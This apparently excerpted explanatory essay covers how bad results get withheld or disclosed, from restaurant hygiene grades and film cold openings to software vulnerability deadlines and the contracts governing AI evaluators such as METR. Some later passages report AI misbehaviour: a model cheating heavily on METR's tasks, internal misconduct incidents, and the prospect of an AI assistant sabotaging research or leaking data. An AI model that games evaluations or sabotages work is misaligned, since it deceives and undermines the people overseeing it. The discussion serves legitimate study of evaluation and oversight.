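Hygiene improved almost as much where restaurants could choose whether to display their grade card as where display was compulsory. Unraveling predicts this, but Jin and Leslie don't rely on the result, because owners could see that display would probably become compulsory and may have cleaned up early. By the end of the year, four in five restaurants were in cities that required display.

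The revenue figures are better evidence of how diners reacted. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Where it was voluntary, the researchers could not detect a penalty for a B or a C. If diners had treated a missing card as a bad grade, hiding the card would not have protected these restaurants. But the estimates are imprecise, and they suggest a smaller gain for B and C restaurants than for A restaurants. The data also don't record which restaurants had their cards in the window.

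Diners had some reason not to assume that a missing card meant a bad grade. In the first three months of 1998, most restaurants had no card because they had not yet been inspected, which is the innocent explanation that Dye's model relies on. Press coverage stressed that display was compulsory without explaining that it was optional in many cities. Jin and Leslie suggest that restaurants in those cities profited from the resulting confusion about what a missing card meant.

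The best-known claim about the Los Angeles grade cards is that they cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, traced the fall to the end of a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California. They found nearly the same "effect" when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not introduced cards. They also found that the separate estimates for voluntary and compulsory display were mostly estimates for 1998 and 1999, so the hospital data can't be used to compare the two regimes.

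Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, under the same title, that admissions did fall relative to central and northern California, but they conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. The cards could still have worked if their effect spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) doubted that it did in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness...?* The illness claim now looks weak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, and say they have no evidence against them.

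### England, Wales and Northern Ireland

UK food hygiene ratings provide a better count of which ratings businesses hide. Inspectors rate food businesses from 0 to 5 under one scheme in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Businesses must display the rating at their premises in Wales (since 2013) and Northern Ireland (since 2016), but display is optional in England. The regulator publishes every rating on its website, so anyone can look up a rating that an English café doesn't display.

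In late 2025 the Food Standards Agency sent auditors posing as customers to 1,336 businesses. They found a rating sticker at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England. In England, 81% of businesses rated 5 had a sticker up, compared with 51% of those rated 4 and 29% of those rated 3. In the other two countries, display hardly varied with the rating, although the sample included only 25 businesses there with a rating of 2 or less.

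Businesses rated 0 to 2 make up only about 3% of the total in England, so the agency ran a separate audit of 413 of them. Only 71 had a sticker, and only one was displaying its current rating. Of the 71, 42% were displaying a 5 and 37% a 4, and most of the stickers seemed to be left over from an earlier inspection.

Old stickers are worse for customers than no sticker. The certifier graded honestly and nobody forged anything, but a rating that can go out of date is not quite hard information. Customers who treat a sticker as proof need a way to tell when it was issued. The agency says a few mismatches may have legitimate causes, such as a delay in updating its database.

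The agency's figures allow a rough estimate of what a customer can infer from a door with no sticker. About 77% of English businesses in its telephone survey had a 5, and the estimate below takes that as the national share.

| Current rating | Share of all businesses | Share of businesses with a sticker | Share of businesses without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 89% | 49% |
| 3 or 4 | 20% | 10% | 43% |
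| 0 to 2 | 3% | 1% | 8% |

A poor rating is nearly three times as likely when the sticker is missing, but about half of the businesses without one have top marks. Customers who ignore a missing sticker therefore underestimate the risk, while those who assume the worst, as the unraveling argument implies they should, will avoid many businesses with top marks.

Top-rated businesses with no sticker seem to be mostly careless. When the agency asked English businesses why they didn't display a rating, the most common answers were that they had nowhere suitable to put it (26%) and that they had never received a sticker (18%). Some of these answers may be excuses, since the largest group (20%) said a better rating would change their minds. But even businesses with good ratings often don't bother to show them. In Wales, nearly every business displays its rating at the door, as required, and most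 have a 5, yet only 8% of those with a website show their rating on it. Businesses that don't bother to display a good rating make it harder to tell which others are hiding a bad one, as untested firms do in Dye's model.

The audit can't separate the effect of the law from other differences between the countries, and it leaves out businesses that customers can't walk into, such as delivery-only kitchens. Still, England uses the same scheme and rating scale as the other countries, and its display rate differs most from theirs among businesses with bad ratings.

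### When the best grades go missing

Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary restaurant hygiene grades from A to D in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) uses inspection results from 2007 to 2013 and finds that only 58% of inspections after the change led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post their grades. Among restaurants with an A, however, those with better results were less likely to post than those with weaker ones.

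The result surprised the researchers. "This got my head spinning," Jin told the American Economic Association (AEA). They favour an explanation that mixes ordinary signalling with *countersignalling*, in which a firm with an excellent reputation withholds its grade because merely good firms post theirs. This is difficult to distinguish from not caring, since a restaurant that is always full gains little from a card. The reason makes no difference to a reader, because in either case a missing card could mean a very high grade or a very low one.

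As Jin recounts in her work on HMOs, Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after a 1990 law made nutrition labels compulsory. When labels were optional, many dressings had none, and all those with one were relatively low in fat. Once labels became compulsory, high-fat dressings lost a good deal of their sales. Fully sceptical shoppers would already have suspected that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, but even they couldn't have told a fairly fatty one from a very fatty one. Part of the fall may therefore have come from shoppers learning which was which.

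### Films that critics don't see

Film studios normally show new films to critics early enough for reviews to appear by opening day. According to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012), they don't do this for about one film in ten, a practice called a *cold opening*. This only delays the reviews, since critics can buy tickets once the film opens, but bad reviews would do much of their damage in the first weekend.

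Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review*, studied 1,303 widely released films. Films that studios withheld from critics before release earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than otherwise similar films, and the fans who saw them tended to be disappointed. The researchers note in a companion paper that unreviewed films tend to be below average in quality. Both results suggest that some of the audience did not take the absence of reviews as a sign of low quality.

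Studios choose which films to open cold, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the gap. Studios might withhold from critics the films whose audiences never read reviews, and those films might have done well anyway. A result in an earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, based on 856 films, counts against this explanation. Cold opening was associated with 15% more revenue at home but no gain abroad or on DVD. Anyone can look up the reviews by the time a DVD is on sale, but a film whose audience ignores reviews should still keep at least some of its advantage.

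Moviegoers seem to follow only one or two steps of the reasoning behind unraveling, according to that draft's estimates. Studios released only 7% of the films in the draft without first showing them to critics, which suggests they expected moviegoers to reason further. If the revenue estimate is right, studios could have made more money by withholding more films. They may have overestimated their audience or wanted to stay on good terms with critics.

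### Reading silence in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, a grade could nearly always be missing for some reason other than a bad result, so it is hard to say whether a reader who doesn't take its absence as a bad sign is making a mistake. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) removed those other reasons in a laboratory experiment. One participant, the sender, had a quality score and could reveal it or stay silent, and another, the receiver, had to judge the score. In theory, these conditions lead to complete unraveling.

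Jin and colleagues found that senders stayed silent more often than the theory predicts. Receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing, and senders generally took advantage of this. So people misread silence even with nothing to confuse them, which makes it more likely that the diners in Los Angeles and the film audiences made the same mistake. Farina and colleagues' experiment on selective evidence supports the same conclusion.

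Receivers in these studies do treat silence as a bad sign, but not as bad a sign as they should, and moviegoers follow the reasoning for only a step or two. Ordinary customers get little of the experience that would help them improve. Someone who sees a bad film learns about that film, but to learn about cold openings in general, they would have to remember which of the films they had seen opened without reviews and compare them with the rest. A diner at a restaurant with no sticker usually never finds out its rating.

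Jin and colleagues found that receivers guessed better when they were told how often senders revealed each score. An overall count, like S&P's "majority", helps less because it doesn't show whether companies with good ratings withheld them too. Similarly, knowing that 30% of English businesses have no sticker doesn't tell a diner whether to worry about a missing one. With the display rate for each rating, the diner can work out that a business without a sticker has about an 8% chance of having a poor rating.

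Only someone who can see the hidden grades can publish such rates, and even they may not see all of them. NCQA acknowledged in its reports that HMOs that refused publication had poor scores. But it could include only 88 of the 161 plans that McCormick and colleagues counted as withdrawn in its 1998 report, because it had no scores for plans that had dropped out altogether.

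## Security test reports and disclosure deadlines for software flaws

Unlike publishing a restaurant's bad hygiene rating, publishing a software flaw can put users in danger, because attackers can read the report too. Software companies therefore have a better reason than avoiding embarrassment to withhold bad security results. Researchers have argued for decades about how long this risk justifies secrecy, and many now give software makers a disclosure deadline.

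### Reports that the client owns

A company that hires testers to attack its systems usually owns their report, and the contract forbids the testers from showing it to anyone else. The report lists each weakness and explains how to reproduce it, so even a company that isn't embarrassed by the results would hesitate to share it.

Customers who ask about security tend to get a summary letter rather than the full test report. The letter lists the testing firm, the dates and the systems covered, and it may add that the testers confirmed the repairs. Suppose testers find nothing serious at one company and twelve serious flaws at another, which fixes them all within a month. Both companies can then show a truthful letter stating that no serious flaws remain. A customer learns that the tested systems were in reasonable shape on a certain date, but not that the second company writes worse software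 and will probably have more flaws by next year. The letter also doesn't cover systems that the company left out of the test.

A SOC 2 report, which follows a standard set by the American accountants' professional body, can show customers bad results that a summary letter would omit. An accounting firm examines how a service company protects its customers' data. In the fuller version, the firm also tests whether the protections worked over a period of months and lists the tests that failed. The company can't delete those failures, but it chooses which topics beyond basic security the report covers. The standard restricts the report to readers who know enough to interpret it, mainly customers and business partners. Companies normally make these readers first sign a confidentiality agreement, which prevents them from warning anyone else about the failures.

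Large customers can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't show them a recent report. They can take the supplier's refusal as a sign of bad results, as the unraveling argument predicts. A small customer who finds no letter on a supplier's website learns much less, because many well-run suppliers don't publish one.

Auditors can set a deadline for publishing the flaws they find. The Open Crypto Audit Project, which organized audits of encryption software, committed to publishing flaws 45 days after first reporting them, whether or not a fix existed.

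While a flaw is unfixed, hiding the report protects customers as well as the company. Once a web service installs the fix on its own machines, every customer is protected, and secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation. Software that customers install themselves stays vulnerable until they update it, so secrecy can still protect them after a fix is released. A company that owns its report can hide it indefinitely, so it never has to decide which case applies.

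### A date that the maker doesn't control

Independent researchers also find flaws in software, and the maker has no contract with them to keep them quiet. Most still tell the maker privately before they publish, a practice known as *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes it as asking "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

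The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has passed reports of flaws to software makers since 1988. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), run by the security company Trend Micro, buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to the makers, according to TechTarget.

The finder first privately sends the maker a technical description of the flaw. Under the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI)'s *Disclosure Policy*, if the maker doesn't reply, ZDI tries again after five business days. If it still can't reach anyone, it may publish 15 business days after the first attempt.

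CERT/CC (2000) announced in October 2000 that it would disclose software flaws 45 days after they were reported, and that limit still stands. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organization to meet, and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help.

A maker that needs longer can ask for an extension. Until November 2026, Project Zero would add 14 days if the maker committed to releasing a fix in that time. It gave longer extensions in only ten of 2,103 cases, according to its FAQ, last updated in July 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019). The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

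If the maker then releases a patch that doesn't work, ZDI sets a new disclosure deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on how dangerous the remaining flaw is.

Finally, the finder publishes. CERT/CC posts the maker's statement alongside its own account, even if the maker disagrees with that account. ZDI plans to publish a summary of its communications with a maker that won't or can't fix a flaw. If a maker told Project Zero it wouldn't issue a patch, the team stopped treating the report as a security matter and made it public, so a maker could keep the 90 days of secrecy only by accepting that it had something to fix.

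The table compares the main terms. Help Net Security described Project Zero's new rule in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

| | CERT/CC | ZDI | Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Project Zero since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 45 days | 120 days | 90 days | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Extensions | Negotiable | Rare, at ZDI's discretion | 14 days if a fix is coming | None as a rule; rare exceptions for hardware |
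| What it publishes if the flaw is unfixed | A public note on the flaw | A limited advisory on how users can protect themselves | Technical details | Technical details |

Under all these rules, the maker can delay publication but can't prevent it. ZDI promises never to keep a flaw "quiet" because the maker doesn't want to deal with it. CERT/CC makes a weaker promise, since it may decline to publish a report at its own discretion.

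Makers lack control because they have no contract with the finder, and a contract can restore that control. Through some bounty programmes, makers pay people who report flaws to them. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal effect of any non-disclosure agreement before reporting a flaw. A finder who accepts payment for silence is acting like a certifier in Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model whom a client pays to hide a bad grade.

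### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report about a week after sending it to the product's maker. The team said it would name the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but give no technical details until later (Willis, 2025).

Unlike secret hiring, the announcements let outsiders see that a bad result existed, but not what it was. Schools were in the same position when the GMAT still reported a "C". The announcements were meant for companies that build on other people's software. A phone maker, for example, often has to wait for a chip maker's fix before it can protect its own customers. With an early announcement, it knows what to ask about. Willis thought attackers would gain nothing, since everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws.

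Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. The announcements don't indicate how serious a flaw is, and Google isn't a neutral party when it draws attention to flaws in competitors' products. The public list that came out of the trial partly addresses the worry about neutrality. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six reported flaws that were still unfixed after the deadline, five of which concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products.

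### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Google's researchers had reported flaws without deadlines for over a decade before Project Zero. According to Google Project Zero, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Similarly, when the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) introduced its first deadline, six months, in 2010, software makers had not fixed about 120 of the flaws it had reported, some of them three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported that ZDI later cut the limit from 180 days to 120.

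Software makers given a disclosure deadline have rarely missed it by much. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 reports. Makers fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 (3%) without a patch. It also observed one maker responding 40% faster over seven years and another releasing security updates twice as often.

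These are Google's own figures, and they have no comparison group. Makers may have begun fixing flaws faster over those years anyway, as more software began to update itself. They may also pay more attention to a report from Google than to one from an unknown researcher, whether or not it sets a deadline. ZDI's backlog is useful evidence because it comes from a different organization, but it shows only that makers were slow without a deadline.

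The timing of recent repairs is another hint that makers work towards the deadline. The November 2026 list includes 57 fixed flaws that Project Zero had reported that year, with a median repair time of 42 days. Fourteen repairs came in the last 20 days before the deadline and only three came after it. However, a few large batches of fixes from the same companies account for much of this pattern.

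Deadlines can also distort the order in which software makers fix flaws. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some makers fixed the flaws it reported before those reported by people who had set no deadline. If the other flaws were more serious, users may have been worse off. Project Zero responded that more researchers should set deadlines, so that makers would again prioritize flaws by importance. That works only if makers can hire enough people to meet all the deadlines.

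### Users who patch late

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the maker, but it can also put users at risk because some install updates weeks or months late. Once the finder publishes the details, attackers can use them against anyone who hasn't updated. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reported that Project Zero responded to this objection in 2021 by waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details.

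In November 2026, Project Zero stopped withholding the details of a flaw for an extra month after a patch. A patch already shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI systems have made it much quicker to work out the rest. Project Zero now thinks the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy.

The change gives some users more time to update and others less. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a maker fixed a flaw on day 47, so the details came out on day 77. Under the new rule they come out on day 90, and users have 43 days to update instead of 30. If the maker takes 83 days, users have only 7, whereas the old rule gave them 30 however long the maker took. Users of quick makers will lose much of their extra time when the limit falls to 30 days, because even a maker that takes only 20 days will leave its users 10.

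Nobody knows very well how long users wait for fixes. Project Zero couldn't say when 46 of the 57 fixes on its list first reached a user's device.

### When AI systems find flaws in bulk

In 2026, AI systems began to find flaws faster than people could deal with them. The AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Within a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

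These organizations' agreements initially limited what they could share. Anthropic told Reuters that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that Anthropic loosened the terms in May 2026 so that partners could share information with other companies, governments and the public.

Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, according to a copy of its figures posted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 629.

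Many of those reports were recent, so the share fixed looks worse than it is. But by November, maintainers had known about the flaws in the May count for more than five months. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, fewer than 40% of them would have been fixed, while the makers Project Zero reports to fixed 85% of theirs in 90 days. Some of the May reports may have been duplicates or mistakes, but probably not enough to close that gap. Project Zero mostly reports to companies with paid security staff, and a deadline can't do much to speed up fixes from a volunteer who has no more time.

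Anthropic has also had trouble keeping up. By November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. The company says a lack of capacity has kept it and the firms from reporting many of the flaws they have confirmed. No deadline applies to these flaws yet, because it is counted from when the maintainer gets the report.

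Outsiders can still see that unreported findings exist. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, and writing a different description that gives the same hash is practically impossible. Once the disclosure period ends and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company hasn't changed the text.

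The list had 7,349 entries in November. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a hash, and an entry the company withdraws stays on the list with a mark. A finder that used such a list for every result could still hide results, but not how many it was hiding. The weakness is that a finding enters the list only when Anthropic adds it. The commitment dates also come from the company's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

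#### Shorter deadlines

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until attackers find it themselves, and AI systems have made it more likely that they will. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online store in April 2026 and learned that ten people had already reported it, all within six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He wondered how many others had found it and said nothing. In another case, a researcher and Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours.

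Whether this justifies a shorter deadline depends on how makers respond. Let q be the chance that an attacker independently finds a given flaw in any 30-day period. If the maker takes 90 days to fix it, the chance that no attacker learns of it first is (1 − q)³. If a 30-day deadline makes the maker finish in 30 days, the chance rises to 1 − q. If the maker still takes 90 days, publication on day 30 tells every attacker and the chance falls to zero. When a share s of makers speed up, the shorter deadline is better if

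s(1 − q) > (1 − q)³, so s > (1 − q)²

If q is 2%, the shorter deadline is worth it only if at least 96% of makers speed up. That threshold falls to 64% if q is 20% and to 25% if q is 50%.

This treats every published flaw as one that attackers can use. Google Project Zero used to dispute that, arguing that a typical report covers only one part of what an attack needs, and that anyone able to supply the rest could have managed without the report. AI systems have weakened that argument too. Anand used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in 30 minutes, a job that once took experts days. The same tools therefore make long secrecy less useful and early publication more dangerous, and it is hard to judge from outside which effect matters more.

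Current repair times suggest that a sudden change would have gone badly. Of 84 flaws on Project Zero's 2026 list that were at least 30 days old in November, makers had fixed only 18 within 30 days. They were working to a 90-day limit, so they can presumably go faster, but they would have to do so for nearly four in five of these flaws.

The makers that Project Zero consulted raised this point, warning that an immediate switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and that makers with no hope of meeting the date might stop trying. In response, Project Zero spread the change over more than a year. The researcher Marcus Hutchins still expects maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

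According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, makers will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others that Anthropic reports from January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) had allowed 90. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full details. Project Zero doesn't vary its deadlines by severity, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw. But a minor flaw does less harm when they find it, which is a reason to let an overworked maintainer fix it later.

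At the same time, Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline. No maker could have forced it to do so, but a finder who sets a deadline can also change it.

Other organizations have responded to the flood of reports by disclosing flaws sooner. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 in August 2026. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked its security reports, had noticed that maintainers either fixed a flaw within a few weeks or left it until the deadline, so the extra time achieved little. Linux kernel developers go further and immediately disclose reports that look AI-generated, because they think attackers probably already know about those flaws. Catanzaro thought this was too harsh on maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure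 window* (2026).

A year earlier, OpenAI had taken the opposite approach in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). It set no default deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software, because it expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix. It kept the right to publish when it judged that the public interest required it. Without a deadline, though, a software maker has as little reason to hurry as it had before Project Zero.

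### Flaws in AI models

AI models can also have flaws, such as leaking personal information from their training data or giving dangerous help that their developers meant them to refuse. Outside researchers find many of these flaws, and several groups have proposed handling them like software flaws.

At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted the handling of flaws in software and in AI models. When he tested software security for a living, he had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. For flaws in AI models, his procedure was to write a paper and put it online. When many companies build a flawed model into their products, he said, it isn't clear whether to tell the developer or all of those companies. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which helped organize the workshop, also reported a proposal for "coordinated flaw disclosures",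 which Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented as a counterpart to the software scheme. It would include fuller documentation of what each model is for, automated checks of reported flaws, and a way to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw.

Such disputes are rarer for ordinary software. Google Project Zero says it seldom disagrees with software makers even about how serious a flaw is. With an AI model, the developer and the researcher may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and they can't settle that by examining the program's code.

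#### Protecting the finder

Researchers can often examine a program on their own computers without needing anything further from its maker, but to test a model that runs on the developer's machines, they need an account and must accept the developer's terms to get one. If their tests break those terms, the developer can close the account or threaten to sue. The developer therefore has some of the control over outside researchers that a company has over testers it hires.

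Many speakers at the workshop therefore wanted *safe harbours*, which are legal and technical protections for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. These protections don't necessarily include a right to publish. Since 2016, France has had a safe harbour for people who report software flaws, but according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, it covers them only if they report to the government's security agency and nobody else. A researcher who relied on it would be safe from prosecution but would give up the threat of publication that makes a deadline work.

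#### When there is no clean patch

A software patch normally removes a flaw, and anyone can check that the flaw is gone, but retraining an AI model may only make a bad answer less frequent. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the workshop that this element of chance makes AI systems harder to evaluate than software.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request 2% of the time. The developer announces a fix, and a researcher tries 50 more requests without seeing the problem. If the fix had done nothing, that would still happen about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The researcher would need about 150 attempts without a failure to bring that figure down to 5%, and even then the flaw might remain at a lower rate or reappear when someone words the request differently.

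Project Zero's new disclosure rule suits AI models better than its old one. Until 2026, the rule depended on whether a flaw was "fixed", and the team repeatedly argued with makers over whether they had really fixed it. The team now publishes on a set date and reports the state of the repair as information. Applied to AI models, the old rule would lead to long arguments over whether a model was fixed, which a set date avoids.

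Deciding what to publish on that date is harder. Published details of a software flaw do harm until users install the patch. If an AI model's flaw has no complete remedy, the details could stay useful to attackers for as long as people use the model. When the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can change it for everyone at once or block certain requests. The developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

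ZDI's limited advisory is probably a better pattern for such cases than Project Zero's full technical report. A researcher could publish what goes wrong, how often it happened in testing and what the developer has done about it, but withhold the wording that triggers the failure. Customers could then decide whether to rely on the model. The researcher could also publish a hash of the full report at the start, as Anthropic does for software flaws, to prevent disputes about what the report contained.

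Developers train their models in similar ways, so one flaw may also affect several developers' models. Anthropic's early proposal *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which developers would disclose significant risks and their remedies to each other. That would help them repair their models. Customers would need a separate promise that flaws would be published, because a developer has no more reason to announce a flaw it heard about from a competitor than one it found itself.

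## What AI evaluators' contracts let them publish

Anyone with an account can test an AI model after its public release. Evaluators need the developer's help to test a model before release, and to run some of the most informative tests at any time, such as tests of a version without safeguards. Developers give this help under contracts that also control what the evaluator may publish. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts.

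### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published the excerpts, which it calls illustrative, in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). They seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement, since some passages use "Supplier" for the evaluator and another refers to a "Researcher". The supplier terms are stricter.

A supplier either keeps the right to use its own work in research and academic publications or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence. OpenAI would need to license the work back only if it owned it, so OpenAI may legally own some evaluators' reports.

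The supplier may publish only for non-commercial purposes, may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and must get OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing it or showing it to anyone else. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer, though the full contracts might.

An evaluator that designs a test, runs it and writes up the result must keep that work secret for OpenAI, because confidential information includes the supplier's own work. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a supplier can't quote the clause that restricts it unless OpenAI agrees.

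Anything a supplier discovers by using a "non-public" model is also confidential. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the date the supplier proposes to publish. If OpenAI releases the model after the test but before that date, the result is no longer confidential on this ground. But the supplier's work is still confidential on other grounds, and it still needs OpenAI's approval.

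A model's release matters more under the researcher terms. Researchers can publish results from the version OpenAI made generally available without its approval, as long as the publication is non-commercial. Publishing results from any other version requires written approval. The duty of secrecy also ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is a long time in this field. An evaluator whose duty of secrecy about GPT-4o ended in August 2026 would have been free to discuss a model that OpenAI had already replaced several times.

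Suppose a researcher finds in June that a test version of a model gives dangerous help in 30 of 100 attempts. OpenAI retrains the model and releases it in July. The researcher can repeat the test on the released version and publish the new figure, say 5 in 100, without permission, but needs permission to publish the original figure, which would show readers how much the model's safety depends on late retraining. If OpenAI does not release the model, or gives it only to its own staff, the researcher has no public version to retest, and OpenAI controls whether the finding is published, at least until the two years are up.

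METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, argued in a January 2025 post that models may be dangerous even when only the developer's staff can use them, according to the list in METR's *Updates*. For example, an employee's AI assistant could sabotage research or leak data.

A gradual release also extends the developer's control over what evaluators publish. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organizations, and METR published a summary of its tests the same day. The model was still non-public as the supplier terms define it, so an evaluator bound by those terms would have needed permission even to report what the released version could do.

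### What METR has disclosed about its terms

METR has described the terms of several of its tests. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-4 and Claude before their release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* later explained that METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release the models. METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

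By August 2025, when METR published its report on GPT-5, it could tell readers much more, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said the cuts didn't affect the report's conclusions or tone.

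In October 2025, METR published a review of OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what a malicious user could do with it. METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six and only partly addressed the other, which was to set clear criteria for when a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

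OpenAI asked for one substantive cut to that review. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR removed the comparison and says its conclusions stayed the same. But the comparison concerned the criteria for dangerous capability, which were the subject of the one urgent recommendation METR thought unfinished. METR still published its criticism that OpenAI had not disclosed those criteria, but readers can't tell how much the missing evidence mattered.

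OpenAI had also limited what METR's review could cover, which restricts what an evaluator can publish even when it has complete freedom over its text. A recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could get. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model at all.

The November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went through the same approval as the one on GPT-5. METR concluded that further development over the next six months posed little risk of the kinds it studied. It based this partly on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, which it summarized in a table. For one important assumption, about how fast the models might improve, METR wrote in the table only that OpenAI "shared confidential information", so readers have no evidence to check.

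METR's June 2026 note on GPT-5.6 Sol is the most explicit about these limits. OpenAI's communications and legal teams again had to approve the text. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and not judge its conclusions about safety, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR adds that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

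That legal right covered much of what a reader would want to know. METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on these tasks that the estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR didn't trust any of these figures. Its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others rested partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Much of what it reported about the model's misbehaviour also came from incidents inside OpenAI. METR could freely publish results that used only public information, but its conclusions about risk also depended on nonpublic information.

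### Testing without permission

METR also tests some models without involving their developers, and nobody else approves those reports. METR lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026 and labels 12 of them "Partnership". The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR published its reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 about six or seven weeks after the models came out, while its reports on OpenAI's models have often appeared on release day.

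People deciding whether to use a new model want the evaluator's report on the day it's released, and they want to know what the developer knows. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning, a version trained not to refuse requests, and information about incidents inside the company, none of which an ordinary customer gets. Downloadable models like DeepSeek's are easier to test independently, because an evaluator can run and modify them on its own machines.

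So the evaluator can choose between a report it controls and one based on better evidence. It can partly combine the two by retesting a model after its public release and publishing those results on its own authority. Still, every report on METR's list about an OpenAI or Anthropic model came from a partnership.

### Tests that nobody knows about

According to METR's account of its confidentiality rules, only the METR researchers testing an unreleased model know who developed it. They refer to the model by a random codename such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when talking to someone who already knows who the developer is.

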